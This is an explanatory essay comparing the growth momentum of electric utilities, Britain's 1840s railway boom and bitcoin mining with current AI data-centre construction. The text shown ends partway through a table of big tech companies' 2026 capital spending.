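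The law probably did most of its damage by keeping load factors low. A utility confined to one parish of offices, or of wealthy homes, cannot add a chemical works ten miles away to use its capacity when local demand is low, and it has no use for a turbine that would supply half the city. Business strategy differed too. London companies sold light at a high profit to hotels, public buildings and rich households, whereas Insull accepted a small profit on each unit and sold far more. The two causes are hard to separate, since a company that can't expand has less to gain from low prices.

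Understanding Society notes that Berlin's utility, like Chicago's, built a few large stations, but sold mainly to big industrial firms and the transport system. Although the same machines were on sale in all three cities, the industry developed differently in each. While the system was young, political choices about who could supply whom had a large effect on how far it grew. Britain was able to revise its choices in the 1920s, when its government asked Insull to preside over the planning of a national grid.

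### When larger plants stopped paying

Engineers made electricity cheaper mainly by raising thermal efficiency, the share of the fuel's heat that a plant turns into electricity, and by building larger units, which cost less per kilowatt. They raised efficiency by using hotter steam at higher pressure. By the late 1960s both methods had largely stopped lowering costs, because hotter steam needed expensive alloys and very large units broke down more often. In the mid-1970s a typical plant still used about three units of fuel energy to produce one of electricity. Hirsh calls this levelling-off technological stasis, and he blames the habits of utility executives, engineers and manufacturers as much as the hardware.

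Larger plants had driven the growth loop by making electricity cheaper, but new construction now made it more expensive. According to the *National Energy Outlook*, the full cost of a large plant started in mid-1974 was about five times that of one started in 1967. Labor, materials and borrowing cost more, safety and environmental rules required more equipment, and projects took nine years to complete instead of five. Power from a newly ordered system would cost 20 per cent more than the average from existing plants, so a utility that grew had to ask its commission for higher prices.

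The load factor was also falling, from 65.5 per cent in 1960 to 61.2 per cent in 1974. Air conditioners were partly responsible. Utilities had promoted them as another way to sell power, but so many people ran them on the same hot afternoons that they created a new peak in demand.

After the oil embargo of 1973 and a coal strike in 1974, fuel costs per kilowatt-hour nearly doubled in a year. The average price of electricity rose by 24 per cent, and consumption fell slightly for the first time in more than a generation. In New England, prices rose by 39 per cent and people used 2.2 per cent less electricity, while in the Mountain states prices rose by 9 per cent and people used 5.8 per cent more. The regions also differed in other ways, including population growth, but the pattern suggests that customers were responding to price. Growth in demand had seemed inevitable while electricity was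 getting cheaper every year.

### How long managers kept ordering plants

Construction had become a poor investment well before demand fell. Utilities earned more than investors required in 1966 and 1967, matched the requirement in 1968 and fell short every year after that. Yet their spending on construction nearly doubled, from $8.3 billion in 1969 to $16.4 billion in 1974. Spending more despite poor returns looks like momentum, but part of the increase reflects plants becoming more expensive. Utilities, as monopolies, also had to supply their customers, whose consumption was still growing by nearly 8 per cent in 1973.

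Once consumption stopped growing, most managers acted within a year. Browne, in *New England and the Energy Crisis*, reports that utilities postponed or cancelled about 235 power plants in 1974. In the second half of that year they deferred about half of all nuclear projects and cancelled nine units, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. They mostly finished the plants that were well under way. By the end of 1975 the country's generating capacity exceeded the summer peak by 34 per cent, compared with an accepted safety margin of 20 per cent. Plants due by 1980 could have met growth in demand of 7.6 per cent a year.

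Postponing a plant makes sense if demand may recover, because the utility can still build it later. Nearly everyone expected demand to recover. An industry committee forecast that it would grow by 5.3 to 5.8 per cent a year up to 1990, and federal officials expected annual growth of 5.4 per cent for the next decade. In 1977 forecasters still expected the country to have about 75 gigawatts more capacity by the summer of 1982 than it actually had.

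Cancellations therefore came late. NRC (1982), a count by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission of units that had at least applied for a construction permit, lists 55 cancellations between mid-1974 and the end of 1981. Utilities cancelled only 11 of these units in the first three fiscal years and 40 in the next four. They also cancelled projects that had no permit before those that did. They cancelled 15 units that already had a permit, nine of them after September 1980. The rule for finishing a half-built data centre predicts this order, since each dollar already paid makes completion more attractive. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 also raised the cost of finishing reactors, so lower demand does not explain all the later cancellations.

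New reactor orders are better evidence of momentum, because no earlier contract required them. Utilities placed the last one in 1978, four years after electricity consumption first fell. Congressional Digest's *U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (1998) reports that utilities had cancelled more than 100 reactors, including every one ordered after 1973. But orders had collapsed after 1974, so only a few managers were that slow to respond to weaker demand.

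Utilities were much slower to respond to the end of technical progress. Costs per kilowatt began to rise around 1970, yet utilities placed their largest burst of reactor orders between 1970 and 1974. According to Blackwell's synopsis of Hirsh's 1989 book on the industry, most managers did not recognise how severe the technical problems were, or did not want to believe it. They had spent their careers watching each plant outperform the one before. No contract made them order another. Hughes counted attitudes formed by long success as part of a system's momentum, and here those attitudes seem to have mattered more than the existing plants.

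By 1983, mistaken orders had cost utilities almost $10 billion, in 1982 dollars, at 26 nuclear sites where they had each spent at least $50 million before giving up. Power Magazine recounts the best-known failure, at the Washington Public Power Supply System, which set out to build five reactors for the Pacific Northwest. In 1982 it abandoned two of them, one 25 per cent complete and the other 17 per cent, which led it to default on $2.2 billion of bonds.

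*Nuclear plant cancellations*, an article in the journal *Energy*, finds that electricity customers and taxpayers bore the great majority of the costs of abandoned reactors, although they had little or no control over the planning. This may help explain the delay, since managers would take the blame for a blackout while customers paid for a surplus. Too little capacity was also a real risk. In 1980 federal auditors warned in the GAO report *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* that further cancellations could increase oil use and make supply less reliable. Some spare capacity was reasonable protection against a shortage, but the industry had far more than it needed.

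### What happened to the mature system

Managers also began to lose control in the 1970s, when state regulators who had once readily approved new plants started to press for energy efficiency. In 1978 Congress passed the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act (PURPA) to encourage renewable energy and cogeneration, which produces electricity and useful heat from the same fuel. According to Resources' *Electric utilities face increased competition*, utilities had to buy power from qualifying independent producers at the utilities' "avoided cost", roughly what they would have spent to generate the power or buy it elsewhere.

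Congress had not intended PURPA to undermine the argument that only a regulated monopoly could supply electricity cheaply, but the law did so because many of the independents could match the utilities' costs. A 1992 law let states open their markets, and 23 states had passed laws to do so by October 2000. California's new market then failed. Wholesale prices soared, one of the state's largest utilities went bankrupt, and seven other states put their plans on hold.

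California's crisis also showed how quickly a government could reduce demand. The state offered rebates on efficient appliances and expanded its conservation programmes, and consumption fell by almost 7 per cent in 2001, though higher prices and public alarm may also have contributed.

Hughes's original phases end with a system that has momentum and a settled regional style. Sovacool and colleagues add later phases of reconfiguration, contestation, and stagnation and decline. Managers can reconfigure a system while keeping control of it, by linking separate networks or dropping unprofitable customers. Outsiders may contest that control after a sudden crisis, or as the system gradually meets people's needs less well. In stagnation and decline, growth fades, service may deteriorate, and those in charge lose control.

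The amendment is useful because it allows control and growth to change separately. American utilities stopped growing rapidly in 1974, several years before independent producers seriously challenged their control, and consumption kept rising slowly for decades afterwards. Stagnation therefore came before contestation, and output never went into lasting decline. Sovacool and colleagues allow the phases to overlap, which accommodates the American case but also means that the scheme cannot predict what will happen next. Hughes thought only an enormous shock such as a war could disrupt a mature system's momentum, whereas Sovacool and colleagues cite Hirsh's earlier work to argue that regulation and social movements can do it when the technology is changing too.

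### How far the comparison with AI goes

The costs of AI computing resemble Insull's. Chips cost nearly as much idle as busy, so an operator who keeps them working day and night can charge less, and some AI companies already offer discounts on work that can wait. If lower prices attract enough new users, operators have a reason to build another data centre. Developers also depend on each generation of technology improving on the last. If larger training runs stopped producing better models, developers would be in the position of utility managers around 1970 and would be just as tempted to treat the problem as temporary.

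Power plants hold their value much longer than AI chips. Browne found that utilities wrote off about 3 per cent of the value of their plant each year, which implies a life of about 33 years. A utility that stopped building in 1974 could still run most of the same equipment in 1984, whereas an AI developer that stopped buying chips would soon have less useful capacity. The developer's past purchases therefore commit it for a shorter time, but it has to keep spending just to stay the same size, and an outsider could mistake that replacement spending for growth.

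Utilities also had a duty to supply all the electricity their customers used. An AI developer has no such duty when it plans a training run, because it decides how large the run will be and could choose a smaller one without cutting off any users.

No commission guarantees an AI company a return on its data centres, so shareholders and lenders lose money if demand disappoints. They might react sooner than electricity customers could in the 1970s, because they can sell their shares or refuse to lend. The power supply is a partial exception, because the plants and lines a regulated utility builds for data centres last for decades, and other customers may have to pay for them if the data centres close early or never open.

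## Why did railway building continue after the 1840s investment boom collapsed?

In the late 1840s, during what historians call the Railway Mania, British railway shareholders lost confidence and sold. Share prices fell for four years, but construction spending kept rising for the first two. These investors had no commission promising them a return and no captive customers to cover their losses. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010) compares their spending in the peak year to more than $1 trillion in the American economy at the time he wrote.

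### How promoters raised the money

Promoters of a new line began by publishing a prospectus that described the route and invited applications for shares. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) explains that successful applicants paid a 10 per cent deposit and received a certificate, called scrip, that they could exchange for shares if the company was formed. By the end of November the promoters had to send Parliament detailed plans and a contract in which subscribers agreed to provide three-quarters of the capital. A committee of five members, who each declared no personal interest in the line, examined the proposal. Every line needed its own Act of Parliament, because without one a company could not force landowners to sell. Construction usually began about a year after the Act and took several more years.

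The shares were partly paid, so holders still owed most of the price. The directors "called" for the rest in instalments as the work went on. Campbell (2010) reports in *Bubbles and Leverage* that by the end of 1845, London's stock exchange listed 186 new railway companies whose shareholders had promised £158.0 million and paid £15.6 million, enough to build about 18 of the railways.

Suppose a merchant subscribes for 50 shares of £20 each and pays a deposit of £2 on each. He has spent £100 and owes another £900. If investors then expect a fully paid share to be worth £22, each of his partly paid shares should sell for about £4, since the buyer takes over the £18 still to pay. A 10 per cent rise in the value of the railway has doubled his money. Campbell found that in 1845 subscribers who sold on the first day of trading roughly doubled their deposits on average, though the same shares would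 have gained at most about 7 per cent if they had been paid for in full.

Now suppose the company has called another £8 a share, so the merchant has paid £500 and owes £500, and investors now value a fully paid share at only £12. Each of his shares is worth £2, and he has lost most of what he put in. But he should still pay the remaining £10 a share, because he will then own shares worth £12 each. If that value falls to £7, he would rather give up the shares than pay £500 for property worth £350.

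Calls for further payment on railway shares bound shareholders only partly. Two months after a missed call, the company could either declare the shares forfeit or sue the shareholder for the money with interest, so he could not count on escaping the debt by giving up his shares. Some companies preferred forfeiture, however, and Campbell found that holders defaulted more often when the call exceeded what the share would be worth afterwards.

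Selling shares didn't slow construction either, because the buyer had to pay any later calls, but it did lower the price. Campbell examined 971 calls and found that a share fell by an average of 9.7 per cent, relative to other railways, in the week of a call. Over five weeks the fall was only 4.7 per cent, which suggests that some holders were selling to raise cash and that part of the fall was temporary.

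### New lines and old ones

Odlyzko's figures make it possible to separate decisions to start railways from spending on railways that investors had already agreed to build.

| Year | Miles authorised | Investment (£ million) | Miles open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 4.8 | 2,044 |
| 1844 | 805 | 5.0 | 2,148 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 13.1 | 2,441 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 30.0 | 3,036 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 43.9 | 3,945 |
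| 1848 | 371 | 33.1 | 5,345 |
| 1849 | – | 24.8 | 6,032 |
| 1850 | 8 | 13.1 | 6,621 |

The best-known index of railway shares fell 64 per cent, from a peak of 167.9 in July 1845 to a low of 60.5 in October 1849. Railway investment peaked in 1847 at about 7 per cent of national income (7.3 per cent by Odlyzko's figures, 6.7 by Campbell's).

Parliament authorised a record 4,538 miles of railway in 1846, but promoters had submitted those plans by November 1845, when share prices had been falling for only about three months. The lines authorised in 1847 are better evidence of how promoters responded to the fall, because they had had another year to reconsider. Parliament authorised 70 per cent fewer miles that year, and almost none by 1850. New projects nearly stopped while work on the old ones continued, as we would expect if people had been choosing growth and then stopped.

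They did so slowly, though, partly because the news was mixed. The 1,354 miles of 1847 still equalled two-thirds of the whole network of 1843. *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'* (Campbell, 2010) shows that the dividends of established railways kept rising until July 1847, when they reached 7.2 per cent of the capital shareholders had paid in. By the end of 1850 they had fallen to 2.9 per cent.

Many of the authorised lines were never built, despite having an Act of Parliament and a list of subscribers. Parliament approved nearly 9,800 miles between 1844 and 1848, and the network grew by about 5,300 between 1843 and 1852, leaving some 4,500 miles unbuilt by then. *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) gives rounder figures of 8,000 miles approved and 4,000 built.

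### Were the investors irrational?

Odlyzko thinks they were, at least collectively. They were planning to expand a network of about 2,000 miles to more than 20,000 in half a dozen years, and he argues that by mid-1846 anyone could have worked out that there would not be enough traffic to pay for it. That October, the science writer Dionysius Lardner published a survey that pointed to meagre profits for the industry as a whole, but investors ignored it.

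He traces the mistake to an earlier boom. Prices had also collapsed after a railway mania in the mid-1830s, but construction had continued through a depression and the lines had then paid well. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, calls it a wildly speculative episode that was nevertheless profitable. People who remembered it had some reason to keep their shares through a slump. Most critics in the 1840s worried about how construction would be funded and assumed that the finished railways would do well. Investors could therefore blame falling prices on the calls for further payments on their shares, and expect a recovery when the calls stopped. Campbell's figures suggest that the calls were partly to blame.

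Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, concludes instead that investors forecast the near future well and the more distant future badly, and that they acted sensibly on what they expected. For each of 417 weeks, he compared established railways with 22 of the largest other companies, such as banks, insurers and canals, to see whether railway shares were unusually expensive for the dividends they paid. After he allowed for differences in risk, railway shares were too expensive in 80 weeks. When he also allowed for how dividends actually changed over the next two years, they were too expensive in none. When he extended this to six years, they were too expensive in 41. The potato blight, the financial crisis of 1847 and the number of lines Parliament would approve were all hard to foresee in early 1845.

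Most of the investors were not amateurs either. Campbell and Turner found in the subscriber lists that Parliament printed that women and clergymen, the stereotypical naive investors, had put up 1.2 per cent of the capital, while merchants had put up 30.7 per cent. Some subscribers must have sold quickly, so we can't tell from the lists who still held the shares in 1848. And Odlyzko alleges that nearly everyone in the business shared the same error, in which case experience would not have protected investors from it.

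Both sides accept that investors misjudged the long run, but they disagree about whether investors could have known better. Campbell seems to me to have the better case for 1845, when nobody knew how many lines Parliament would authorise, but a weaker one from the summer of 1846, when the total was public. His main test also covers only railways already operating before the boom. For the new lines, where most of the money went, he had to rely on a rougher comparison of share prices with the capital paid in.

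If investors still expected good profits in 1847, as Odlyzko believes, they chose to keep spending on construction that year, however mistakenly. Calls for further payment on their shares and half-built lines explain more of what happened after they gave up hope, which most of them did in 1848 or 1849.

### What it cost to stop

By 1850 few shareholders wanted to spend more. Odlyzko says they continued because a completed line would earn a small return, while an abandoned one would earn nothing. We can check this reasoning with typical figures from Odlyzko (2012), *The Railway Mania*. Promoters promised lines that would cost about £20,000 a mile and take in £2,000 a mile each year. If running the trains used 40 per cent of revenue, as investors expected, that left £1,200 a mile, a return of 6 per cent a year.

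Lines cost at least 50 per cent more to build than expected, revenue was about a third lower, and half of that revenue went on running costs. A line that cost £30,000 a mile and took in £1,300 made £650, or about 2.2 per cent. Government bonds paid about 3 per cent, so nobody who knew this in advance should have built the line. But a company that found out after spending £15,000 a mile was right to finish, because it would earn £650 on the remaining £15,000, or 4.3 per cent.

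That argument does not apply to lines that companies had not started building, and companies treated those lines differently. In October 1848 several leading railways announced that they would not go ahead with much of their planned construction. Investment fell from £43.9 million in 1847 to £9.9 million in 1851. The cost of stopping varied between lines, and managers mostly stopped where it was low.

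Established companies proposed branches and extensions to keep competitors out of their districts, and these lines often earned very little. An inquiry into the York and North Midland Railway, which Campbell quotes, found that the lines Parliament approved before the Mania returned 7.0 per cent, while those approved in 1845 returned 0.6 per cent and those approved in 1846 returned less than 0.1 per cent.

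A company that wanted to give up a line needed a further Act to release it from its legal obligations. Its original Act committed it to the route, and it might have served notice on landowners that it would buy their land. Earl Granville proposed to spare companies the expense of a further Act (Hansard, *HL Deb 19 February 1850 vol 108 cc1024-5*). The Lord Chancellor objected that people had subscribed to bring a railway to a particular town, and that they ought to be able to get their money back before the company changed its plans. The Duke of Richmond said there were hundreds of such cases, in which companies had "promised everything that was asked of them" to keep others out.

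Parliament passed the bill that August. Under the Irish Statute Book's *Abandonment of Railways Act, 1850*, a company could apply to the Commissioners of Railways to abandon all or part of a line if the holders of three-fifths of the shares represented at a meeting agreed. Once the directors had called that meeting, they could not demand more money from shareholders for the line or sign new contracts for it until the shareholders had voted. If the commissioners approved, the company no longer had to build the line or complete most of the related contracts. It had to compensate the affected landowners and contractors, and an arbitrator would set the amounts. If the company abandoned only part of a line, the commissioners could also order it to repay some of the money of original subscribers who lived near the abandoned section.

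The Act made it cheaper to get permission to cancel a railway, but companies still had to pay much of the cancellation fee. It can't have caused the fall in construction, because spending was already about 70 per cent below its peak by the year it passed. It does show that some companies were still obliged to build railways they no longer wanted. A company that has signed purchase commitments for AI equipment could be in a similar position.

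The network kept growing after 1850, at a slower pace, and reached 10,433 miles in 1860. Odlyzko (2022), in *The railway mania of the 1860s*, estimates that a second investment boom then added about as many miles as the first. According to UK Parliament's *Fire and steam*, Great Britain had 20,000 miles of railway by 1910. The calls for payment on 1840s railway shares had ended long before, so this later growth depended on decisions by new investors.

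### Three countries, three systems

Private individuals paid for almost all of Britain's railways, whereas governments in other countries, including the United States, were heavily involved. The best-known comparison is the sociologist Frank Dobbin's *Forging Industrial Policy* (1994). In Britain, Parliament left promoters to choose the routes and raise the money. French officials thought a national network too important to leave to promoters, so state engineers planned trunk lines radiating from Paris. The French state also prepared the ground for the track and granted private companies the right to operate the trains for a fixed period. American states and towns competed to attract railways by offering them loans, land and share purchases. After many of these ventures ended in losses or scandal, American governments turned to enforcing competition between companies.

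Dobbin attributes the differences to political culture. Each country already had its own idea of how to keep public order and whom to trust with power, and applied it to railways. All three had access to much the same locomotives and rails, so the technology did not determine who would plan, own or pay for the system.

The comparison is less decisive on the question of growth. All three countries ended up with very large networks, as we would expect if railways were simply worth having. Governments had more influence over where the lines went, how quickly they appeared and how many duplicated each other. The economist Mark Casson has argued that about 13,000 miles of well-planned railway could have served Britain as well as the 20,000 it built. Odlyzko (2016) doubts that planners would have achieved this, because only a few people in the 1840s had an accurate idea of what railways would do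 for the economy. A central planner would probably have shared the common errors and built something worse.

### Changing the gauge

The gauge, or distance between the rails, was chosen early and proved much harder to change than the size of the network. George Stephenson built his lines with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, a width he took from colliery wagonways. Isambard Kingdom Brunel chose about 7 feet for the Great Western Railway because he expected wider trains to run faster and more steadily. At Gloucester, where the two systems met, porters had to carry all the goods from one train to another.

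By the mid-1840s Britain had about seven times as many miles of railway in Stephenson's gauge as in Brunel's wider one. A company that changed gauge alone would have cut itself off from its neighbours. In 1846 Parliament required Stephenson's gauge on new passenger lines in Great Britain, with some exceptions. The Great Western laid a third rail on many routes so that both kinds of train could use them, and converted its last wide-gauge track over a weekend in May 1892.

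Railways in the American South changed gauge faster. Most of them used a gauge of 5 feet, which by the 1880s was inconvenient for traffic with the North. Their managers agreed on a date and altered locomotives and wagons in advance. Over two days in 1886, their workers moved one rail three inches inwards along more than 11,000 miles of track.

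## Does bitcoin mining grow without anyone deciding that it should?

Nobody approves the total amount of computing used to mine bitcoin, a digital currency launched in 2009. Anyone with suitable machines and electricity can start or stop mining without permission. By contrast, every British railway of the 1840s had named promoters and needed an Act of Parliament. Bitcoin mining should therefore be at least as likely as any other large technical system to grow without a decision maker.

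### How mining works

Many computers, rather than a bank, keep bitcoin's accounts. Each holds a copy of a shared list of payments, and they need a way to agree on additions to it even if some participants cheat. In *Trust at Scale*, Budish (2024) explains the method, called proof of work. Miners gather recent payments into a block, add an arbitrary string of characters, and put the result through a formula that turns any text into a random-looking code. The block is valid only if the code begins with enough zeros. The only known way to find a string that works is to try one after another, but anyone can check a winning string at once. A block from January 2024 had a code with 19 leading zeros, which occurs about once in 75 billion trillion attempts.

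The winning miner adds the block to the list and receives new bitcoins, plus small fees from the people making the payments. The miners' computing protects the list, because someone who wanted to rewrite past payments would need more computing than all the honest miners combined, but it has no other use. Budish cites estimates that bitcoin uses 0.3 to 0.8 per cent of the world's electricity.

Bitcoin's software has a target of one block every ten minutes. After every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, it checks how long they took and adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle to meet that target. If the number of machines doubles, blocks arrive every five minutes, and a week later the software makes the puzzle twice as hard. Blocks then take ten minutes again, and each machine earns half as many bitcoins as before.

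When the price of bitcoin rises, mining becomes more profitable and people buy machines. The difficulty of mining then rises and each machine earns less, until newcomers no longer expect a profit. Manufacturers can supply only so many machines at a time, so *A System Dynamics Model of Bitcoin* (2020) includes a delay between higher profits and more computing. A miner can gain a temporary advantage with machines that use less electricity per attempt, but it disappears once competitors buy them too and the difficulty rises again.

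### What the reward pays for

Miners join while they expect a profit and leave when they expect a loss. In the long run, their total daily cost should therefore approach the total daily reward, a result that economists call the free-entry condition:

$$N\,c = 144 \times 3.125 \times P.$$

Here $N$ is the amount of computing, $c$ is the daily cost of owning and running one unit of it, and $P$ is the price of a bitcoin. The software pays miners 3.125 bitcoins for each block, and they compete for about 144 blocks a day, or about 450 bitcoins. Fees add less than 1 per cent. Basis Desk's *Bitcoin Miners Restructure Power and Evict Rigs for AI* (2026) gives a price of $56,109 on 3 December 2026, which made the 450 bitcoins worth about $25.2 million.

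The reward does not depend on $N$, so if miners doubled their computing, they would still share the same $25.2 million. More efficient machines do not reduce total spending, because if $c$ fell by half, the reward would support twice as much computing. *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Alsabah, 2021) points out that the condition holds exactly only when all miners have the same costs. Miners with unusually cheap electricity can keep some profit.

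Spending on bitcoin mining has grown mainly because bitcoin's price has risen. *Capital Costs Protect the Network* (Kılıç and Akar, 2026) notes that the price rose from about $400 to about $72,000 over ten years, or 180-fold. The software halves the reward in bitcoin roughly every four years, and three halvings cut it to an eighth over that period, but the daily reward in dollars still rose more than twentyfold. No manager chose that increase, but it resulted from people's decisions to buy bitcoin.

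### Why machines keep running at a loss

Kılıç and Akar measure computing in petahashes per second. A petahash is a thousand trillion attempts, which about four current machines together can make in a second. Kılıç and Akar estimate that between July and early October 2026, one petahash per second earned $35.80 a day and used $21 to $22 of electricity, leaving $14 to $15 towards the cost of the machines. At the price and difficulty of early December, it earned only about $24 a day.

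An owner who has already paid for the machines should still leave them on, because they bring in $2 or $3 a day more than their electricity costs. Buying new ones is harder to justify. One petahash per second of an efficient recent model cost about $25,700 and used about $18 of electricity a day. At December's income it would take more than ten years to pay for itself, and it would probably be obsolete long before then. Dixit found this same gap between the income at which a firm should build and the income at which it should close.

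Based on the same figures, roughly a third of the computing used for mining should eventually shut down, much of it when machines wear out, unless the price recovers or costs fall. If owning and running a petahash per second costs about $36 a day, a daily reward of $25.2 million supports about 700,000 of them. The difficulty in early December implied that about 1.04 million were running. The estimate is rough because Kılıç and Akar inferred the cost of machines by assuming that miners were just breaking even in the summer.

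### When the reward falls

Bitcoin traded above $120,000 in October 2025 and had lost more than half its value by December 2026. Mining shrank too, but by much less. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026) reports that the difficulty fell by about 20 per cent between the end of October 2025 and mid-June 2026, then partly recovered. Figures from the analytics company Glassnode, in 品傳媒's *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61% 全網算力年減8%、礦工收益壓力擴大* (2026), show that the computing rate, the number of attempts per second across the network, was about 8 per cent lower in late November than a year earlier, the first annual fall since 2021.

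Existing machines probably explain much of the difference between the two falls, since their owners lose less by running them than by switching them off. More efficient machines also make mining worthwhile at a lower price. Either way, growth stopped when the reward fell, as we would expect if people had been adding machines for profit.

The difficulty adjustment also limits declines in mining. CoinLab's *Bitcoin mining difficulty falls 9.13% to 134.8 trillion* (2026) describes how miners switched off machines in mid-November and the difficulty dropped by 9.13 per cent. Every remaining machine then earned about 10 per cent more bitcoins. Two weeks later the difficulty rose by 7.61 per cent, apparently because some miners had switched their machines back on. According to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026), this rise cut earnings per unit of computing by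 7.08 per cent.

Halvings reduce the reward even when the price is steady, and miners know about them years in advance. Kılıç and Akar expect the network to adjust to each one only gradually, because miners have already paid for their machines. By their estimate, electricity cost about 60 per cent of the reward in the summer of 2026. If the price and the machines were the same at the next halving, due in 2028, electricity would cost about 120 per cent of the new reward. Miners would lose money on electricity alone, and some would have to switch off.

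### China's ban

In June 2021 the Chinese government shut down bitcoin mining. China had hosted about three-quarters of the world's mining in September 2019, but its share was already falling sharply before the crackdown, according to *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). A later update, *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021), reports that the global computing rate dropped by 38 per cent in the month of the shutdown, roughly China's remaining share.

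The loss lasted about six months. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) gives a low of 57 exahashes per second on 27 June (an exahash is 1,000 petahashes). By 21 December the rate had reached 194, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248. Analysts infer the rate from how quickly blocks arrive, which depends partly on luck, so figures for single days exaggerate the swings.

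Some miners shipped their machines abroad. Others had a new reason to expand, because each remaining machine earned about 60 per cent more bitcoins once the difficulty had adjusted to the loss of 38 per cent of the computing. The price of bitcoin also roughly doubled between June and November, which would have attracted machines even without a ban, so the recovery did not come entirely from replacing the lost computing.

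The American share of mining rose from 16.8 per cent in April to 35.4 per cent in August. Much of this rise required no new machines, since the loss of 38 per cent of the world's computing elsewhere would have raised the American share to about 27 per cent. But American mining itself also grew, from 43 to 71 exahashes per second between August and January. Kazakhstan's share more than doubled by August, but its mining then shrank after power cuts, a week-long internet shutdown and a government crackdown on unregistered miners.

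Mining also continued inside China. Reported activity there fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to 30 exahashes per second in September, more than a fifth of the world total. The Cambridge researchers doubt that anyone could have built so much hidden capacity in a month, and think it more likely that many miners had carried on in secret, using foreign servers to disguise their location. Not all miners can have done this, because the global rate fell. By October 2025 China was back in third place with 14 per cent of the world's mining, according to industry data reported by Reuters and relayed in Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025).

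This looks like momentum by the intervention test, since growth moved elsewhere and the total soon recovered. A simpler explanation is that the ban removed miners but didn't change the reward. Bitcoin's software kept paying for a block every ten minutes, so other miners could earn what Chinese miners no longer did.

### How Ethereum ended mining

Ethereum, the second most valuable cryptocurrency, removed the reward for mining in September 2022, when it replaced proof of work with proof of stake. Its miners had mostly used graphics cards. Budish notes that its founder, Vitalik Buterin, had been discussing proof of stake since 2014. Under proof of stake, participants lock up some of their own currency as a deposit and can lose part of it if they break certain rules. The software picks one of them at random to add each block, so they no longer gain by using more electricity.

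Ethereum's developers spent years preparing to end mining. In December 2020 they launched a proof-of-stake network to test the new system alongside the main network, without handling its payments. In the summer of 2022 they rehearsed the switch on three public test networks. They had also written a "difficulty bomb" into the software, which would gradually make mining so slow that everyone would have to upgrade, but they postponed it several times because the new system wasn't finished. On 15 September, once miners had done a preset amount of work, the updated software stopped accepting mined blocks, and Ethereum's electricity use fell by more than 99 per cent.

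Miners owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment but could not block the change. The coins they mined were valuable only if exchanges, wallet providers and users recognised them, and nearly all of these had adopted the new software. Some miners moved to smaller currencies such as Ethereum Classic, where their arrival quickly reduced everyone's earnings. Others kept a copy of the old network running as EthereumPoW, but it attracted few users. Many switched off their graphics cards or sold them.

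Ethereum mining had specialised firms, sunk investment and people who wanted it to continue, all of which Hughes would have counted as sources of momentum. It still ended once users and developers agreed to stop paying for it. Bitcoin's users could in principle make the same change, but Bitcoin has no group of developers with comparable influence, and many of its owners regard proof of work as essential. Many people choose to keep the rule that pays for bitcoin mining, mostly by leaving the software as it is, though nobody decides how much mining takes place.

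### From mining to AI hosting

Many large mining companies are now turning their sites into data centres for AI. Riot Platforms signed a 20-year, $9.1 billion agreement with Anthropic for 191 megawatts at its site in Rockdale, Texas, as Insider Monkey's *Riot Platforms (RIOT) & CleanSpark (CLSK)* reports. The miner Hut 8 had AI contracts worth $26.6 billion by the summer of 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026). *A top data center provider is spending $500 million* (Amir, 2026) reports that the developer AiOnX bought a large stake in the miner Genesis Digital Assets to convert its sites.

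Riot's agreement is worth about $2.4 million a year for each megawatt. Kılıç and Akar estimate that a megawatt of typical mining machines would bring in about $500,000 a year at December's price and difficulty, and use about $440,000 of electricity. Riot has to provide much more expensive buildings for AI, so these figures overstate the gain in profit. Even so, it is easy to see why a company with a large electricity supply would switch from mining to hosting AI.

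Bitcoin mining machines are useless for AI because their chips can perform only one calculation. Ethereum miners used graphics cards, which were more adaptable, and CoreWeave, now a large provider of AI computing, began as an Ethereum miner. Bitcoin miners can offer AI companies land with a working connection to the electricity grid, which Basis Desk identifies as the main shortage for new AI data centres. It reports that Hut 8, Soluna and MARA are reworking contracts for hundreds of megawatts, and that miners are paying to remove customers who had rented space for mining machines.

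The sites and grid connections have therefore outlasted the technology they were built for, much like the dam at Muscle Shoals, which Hughes described as attracting one project after another. Conversion also makes the evidence from falling prices harder to interpret, because some of the 2026 decline in mining came from companies that had found a better use for their electricity. If those sites keep drawing power for AI, a fall in bitcoin mining need not reduce total computing.

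### Why AI computing is different

Bitcoin's software pays miners a fixed number of coins, however much computing they do. If they all switched off half their machines, they would soon earn the same total reward for half the electricity. AI companies have no such fixed reward and must get their money from customers or investors. More computing may help them do that by letting them train better models or serve more people. If they all halved their computing, they would probably lose some of that money.

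Bitcoin mining also has many more decision makers than AI computing. A single miner who stops has almost no effect on the total amount of mining, and a government that wanted to limit it would have to find thousands of operators, some of them in hiding. Most spending on AI data centres is approved by a few identifiable boards. If one of the largest companies halved its construction, the world total would fall noticeably, at least until its rivals bought the chips it no longer wanted.

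## How much future AI construction are companies already bound to pay for?

Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft and Meta make most of the largest decisions about AI construction. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and servers, at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. AI data centres account for the largest share, but the total includes some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's on robots and satellites.

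| Company | Capital expenditure, Q3 2026 ($ billion) | Change on a year earlier | Plan for 2026 ($ billion) | Free cash flow ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | +118% | about 220 | −42.4 over twelve months |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | +114% | 195–205 | −9.1 in the quarter |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | +30% | about 170 | positive |
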